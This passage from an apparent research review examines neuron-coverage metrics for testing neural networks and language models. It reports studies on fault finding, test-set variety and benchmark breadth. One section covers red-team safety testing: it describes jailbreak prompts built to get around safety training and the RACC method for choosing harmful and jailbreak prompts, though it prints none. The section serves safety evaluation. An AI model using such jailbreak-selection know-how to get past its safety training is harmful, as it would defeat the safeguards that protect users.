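In 2018, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues proposed a set of finer measures called DeepGauge. Some use the range of values each neuron takes on the training data. *K-multisection neuron coverage* divides this range into k equal parts and counts how many the tests reach, while *neuron boundary coverage* counts how often neurons go above or below the range.

*Top-k neuron coverage* needs neither a threshold nor the training data. For each input x and layer l, it selects the k neurons with the highest values, top(x, l, k). It then combines these sets over all layers and inputs and divides by the number of neurons, |N|:

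top-k neuron coverage = |⋃ₓ ⋃ₗ top(x, l, k)| / |N|

DeepGauge's top-k neuron coverage is almost the same as the layer-wise rule behind the Model Utilization Index. They differ mainly in that DeepGauge ranks neurons by raw value, whereas Cao and colleagues rank them by contribution score. Top-k neuron coverage therefore has the same limit on how many neurons one input can add, and it also favours larger test sets.

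### An inactive neuron is not an unexecuted line

If a test doesn't execute a line of code, a bug in that line cannot affect the result. A neural network, however, normally computes every neuron for every input. "Inactive" means only that a neuron's value was below the threshold or that other neurons in its layer had higher values. With a threshold of 0.75, a neuron with a value of 0.74 counts as inactive, though it affects the output almost as much as it would at 0.76. The tests may therefore have exercised an uncovered neuron many times.

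A test set can also activate every neuron and still miss a fault. For example, a driving system might have one neuron for rain and another for pedestrians, and make a mistake only when both are active. A rainy picture of an empty road and a sunny picture of a pedestrian would cover both neurons without revealing the mistake. Twenty neurons that can each be on or off have more than a million possible combinations, but a handful of inputs may be enough to activate all twenty at least once.

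Testers have proposed counting combinations of neurons instead, but the number to count rises steeply with the size of the combination. Llama-2-7B's 352,256 feed-forward neurons form about 62 billion pairs and far more groups of three.

Higher coverage may also test nothing new. Activating another neuron exposes no further behaviour if it responds to the same thing as a neuron already activated, or if its value does not affect the output.

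The problem of combinations also affects benchmarks. A question that combines two familiar abilities in an unfamiliar way may activate no new neurons, so a method such as EffiEval, which selects questions that activate neurons not yet covered, could leave it out.

### Critics and defenders

Zenan Li and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, challenged the evidence that high coverage finds faults. Much of that evidence came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Li and colleagues argued that such examples exist almost everywhere, including in regions that tests have already covered. A search designed to produce errors will find them with or without coverage to guide it, so earlier researchers may have credited coverage with errors that the search itself found.

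In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) raised coverage by giving existing attack algorithms an extra term that rewarded more varied neuron activity. Higher coverage led to fewer defects found, less natural inputs and predictions more biased towards particular classes.

This experiment gives stronger evidence than a correlation would because the researchers changed coverage themselves. However, forcing neurons into unusual activity may spoil inputs in a way that collecting more varied real examples would not. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using coverage as a target than against using it to describe an existing test set.

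Some defenders of coverage replied with more elaborate measures. In 2023, Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed *neural coverage* (NLC), which takes some account of combinations by measuring how the values of neurons in the same layer vary together. Zhenlan Ji and colleagues proposed *causal coverage*, the share of connections between neurons for which the tests reveal a causal influence. Both groups reported good results, mostly on image networks. Coverage might also be useful for measuring how varied a test set is, even if it is poor at detecting faults. This use is much closer to what benchmark researchers want.

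### Harmless typing errors and wrong answers

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested both defences on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared seven measures, including NLC and causal coverage, but left out top-k coverage because it requires a lot of computation. Their results therefore apply to the layer-wise count only by analogy. They averaged each neuron's value over all the tokens in a text.

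To test how sensitive coverage is to classification faults, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They added 5,000 altered copies, with changes that were either harmless or caused the model to make a mistake. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not change the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. If coverage responds to faults, the copies that caused mistakes should raise it much more than the harmless ones.

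The table gives the rise in coverage in percentage points. Decoder-only models, such as Llama, write text one token at a time, while encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a whole text at once.

| Measure | Decoder-only, harmless changes | Decoder-only, mistakes | Encoder-only, harmless changes | Encoder-only, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
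| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Ren and colleagues found that the extra gain in coverage from changes that caused mistakes averaged only 0.32%. In the sum of their published averages over all measures and model types, harmless changes produced about 95% as much gain as changes that caused mistakes. Most of the rise therefore came from adding new texts, whether or not they revealed a fault.

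The exception is the simple threshold measure in decoder-only models, where changes that caused mistakes added about twice as much coverage as harmless changes. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that wrong answers to mathematics problems activated more neurons. But the changes that caused mistakes may also have altered the texts more, which could explain the extra coverage. Comparing copies with equally large changes would help separate these explanations.

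The overall result is discouraging for finding faults but mildly encouraging for measuring a benchmark's breadth, because a measure of breadth should not depend on whether the model answers correctly.

The newer measures were not clearly useful for finding faults either. Adding the texts that caused mistakes lowered NLC in every model tested. NLC depends on how spread out the neuron values are, and texts similar to existing ones can reduce that spread. A variant that ignores such texts gives different results depending on the order of the texts. Causal coverage separated mistakes from harmless changes more consistently, but the differences were at most half a percentage point.

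Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets of near-copies, made by repeatedly altering a small selection of those texts. In Llama-2, neuron coverage was 37.1% for the different texts, 28.4% for an equally large set of near-copies, and 31.3% for a larger set of near-copies. Coverage followed this expected order, highest for the different texts and lowest for the smaller set of near-copies, in 44 of the 55 comparisons in the paper's tables.

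A benchmark researcher could therefore use coverage to detect heavy repetition. But the larger set of near-copies scored higher than the smaller one though it added little content, which is another reason to compare only test sets of equal size.

### Coverage as a guide during testing

Testers also use coverage to decide which inputs to develop further. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, designed measures for this purpose that take account of the many tokens in a language model's answer. Three of them count neurons:

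- *Instant top-k neuron coverage* selects the k neurons with the highest values in each layer, separately at every token, and combines them over all tokens and inputs.
- *Instant hyperactive neuron coverage* counts a neuron if its value exceeds a threshold at one or more tokens.
- *Frequent hyperactive neuron coverage* counts a neuron only if it exceeds the threshold at more than r tokens of the same answer.

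In the layer-wise count, a neuron that passes once because of a comma counts as much as one active throughout a calculation. The frequency rule addresses this weakness, but a high r could exclude neurons that matter, since an important step in a solution may take only one token.

LeCov's testing procedure takes a question from a queue, alters it and gives it to the model. If the model's answer is untrue or toxic, the procedure records a defect. If the answer is acceptable but the altered question raises coverage, the procedure returns the question to the queue to alter it again. As a control, Xie and colleagues returned altered questions to the queue at random.

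Searches guided by neuron coverage found more defects. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, 86% of tests of Llama-2-7B produced a defect when instant hyperactive coverage guided the search, compared with 60% in the random control. Across all four datasets, coverage-guided methods averaged a 76% success rate on this model, compared with 57% for the baselines, which included two searches that do not use coverage. On Vicuna, the averages were closer, at 49% and 43%.

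Some of these defects may come from damaged questions. LeCov's changes include deleting, inserting and swapping words, which can change a question's meaning or make it meaningless. Ren and colleagues avoided swaps because they can turn "I saw a man with a telescope" into "I saw a telescope with a man". Garbled text may also activate unusual neurons, and a search guided by coverage would then favour it and garble it further.

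With gentler changes, such as synonyms and different tenses, Ren and colleagues found smaller benefits. They generated 10,000 altered texts with each method and counted those that caused classification errors:

| Guidance | Errors found |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Values above the training range | 1,801 |
| All three measures together | 2,045 |

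The 15 additional errors found with neuron coverage could easily be due to chance. The combined method's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but random changes would find 2,045 errors in about 12,900 texts if they kept finding errors at the same rate. Guidance therefore saves time only if computing coverage takes less time than trying another 2,900 texts. The combined method took about 265 seconds, but the paper gives no running time for random changes.

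LeCov's measures were less reliable for choosing which existing questions to test first. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, top-k coverage had an average error of 0.49, compared with about 0.6 for random choice. For finding toxic continuations from Vicuna, top-k coverage had an error of about 0.97, compared with about 0.85 for random choice. Neurons that help predict one kind of fault may therefore not help predict another.

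Even if neuron coverage helped find faults, that would not show that a count of activated neurons measures abilities. A search guided by coverage can work by finding strange inputs, whereas benchmark questions are supposed to be clear and typical of the tasks they represent.

### Testing safety with harmful prompts

Other researchers have applied coverage to jailbreak prompts, which are requests that someone has phrased to get around a model's safety training. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) approached coverage from this angle. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, went further and replaced individual neurons with directions related to safety:

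1. They give the model 100 harmful prompts and record its hidden states, the vectors it produces, in the middle layers.
2. They use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which these vectors vary most.
3. For a new prompt x, they measure how far its hidden state h(x) lies from the average μ along each direction vⱼ:

   score = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

4. They count how many directions, combinations of directions or clusters of similar scores the test set reaches.

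One of RACC's six measures is the share of directions in which at least one prompt scores above 5. This resembles neuron coverage, but uses 64 directions instead of thousands of neurons.

Wei and colleagues compared RACC with five neuron-level measures, including top-k coverage, in three models with about 7 billion parameters. They started with a set of harmful requests from one of two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench, and added the same number of prompts of four kinds. The table shows the relative increase in coverage, averaged over the models and, for RACC, over its six measures.

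| Prompts added | Top-k, SorryBench | Top-k, ORBench | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests | 7.3% | 26.6% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Rewordings of harmful requests | 7.8% | 39.3% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Harmless instructions | 28.0% | 82.9% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 9.5% | 30.9% | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Harmless instructions raised top-k coverage most, which makes it a poor guide for safety testing. In another test, half of the candidate prompts were harmless instructions or rewordings, and Wei and colleagues used coverage to choose half of the candidates. On SorryBench, choosing by the five neuron-level measures found an average of 25% of the useful prompts, while random choice would find about 50%. Choosing by RACC's three summary scores found between 66% and 75%.

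Everyday instructions involve a wide range of tasks, so a measure of breadth should rise when someone adds them to a narrow set of harmful requests. The result for harmless instructions is therefore not evidence against using neuron counts on benchmarks.

The rewordings are a more serious problem. They ask for the same thing in different words, so a count of abilities should hardly change. On ORBench, they raised top-k coverage more than new requests did in all three models. On SorryBench, they did so only in Qwen2.5, and new requests raised it more in the other two. Starting coverage was low (about 1% on SorryBench and 5% on ORBench), so the increases are large only in relative terms. Still, the results suggest that wording can affect top-k coverage as much as content does, at least when the requests are similar in kind.

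RACC largely avoids this problem, but only for concepts in its calibration prompts. When Wei and colleagues tested it on kinds of harm absent from those prompts, its score was 25% lower than for an equally large set covering the kinds it was calibrated on. They take this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. It also means that RACC gives lower scores to tests of new kinds of risk, which may be what a tester needs to find.

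This approach might give benchmark researchers a count that is easier to interpret, but they would first have to collect examples of each ability, a step that neuron counts are meant to avoid.

### More topics, same task

Several of these studies also checked whether coverage rises when a test set includes more categories, similar to how Cao and colleagues tested their index with subject labels. The results are informative because the task stays the same while the categories change.

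Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 texts from one class, such as one type of news story or positive film reviews, with 2,500 texts from each of two classes. In Llama-2, neuron coverage rose from 34.7% with one class to 37.1% with two, and neuron boundary coverage rose from 32.7% to 45.0%. Across all models and measures, coverage rose as expected in 30 of 33 cases, counting a further comparison with 2,500 texts from one class. But sorting news stories is the same task whether they are about sport or business, so coverage can rise with little or no change in the abilities a test requires.

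Xie and colleagues found a similar rise with top-k coverage. They generated 1,000 test questions from 100 starting questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The starting questions came from one, two, three or all of its categories, such as health and law:

| Categories | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.5% |
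| Two | 20.2% | 24.9% | 24.8% |
| Three | 21.7% | 26.7% | 26.4% |
| All | 32.1% | 33.7% | 40.8% |

They assume that each category represents a functional feature of a model, and conclude that their measures reflect such features. This is the fault-finding study closest to using neuron counts on benchmarks, because it applies a top-k rule to language models' answers and keeps the number of questions fixed. It is good evidence that top-k coverage responds to variety in subject matter. However, every question tests resistance to misconceptions, and while questions about law and health may require different knowledge, they also use different words.

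Wei and colleagues found a much smaller effect with harmful requests. They compared sets of 100 prompts from two, five and ten categories of harm. Top-k coverage was 0.5% lower with five categories than with two, and 4.8% higher with ten. RACC's average score was 21% higher with five and 52% higher with ten, but part of that rise results from its calibration prompts, which came from the same benchmark and were balanced across the benchmark's categories.

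Refusals could explain the weak response of top-k coverage. Models trained for safety tend to refuse harmful requests in much the same way, whatever the topic, so their top neurons may differ little between categories. If so, a benchmark that spans many subjects could have low coverage only because the model refuses to answer.
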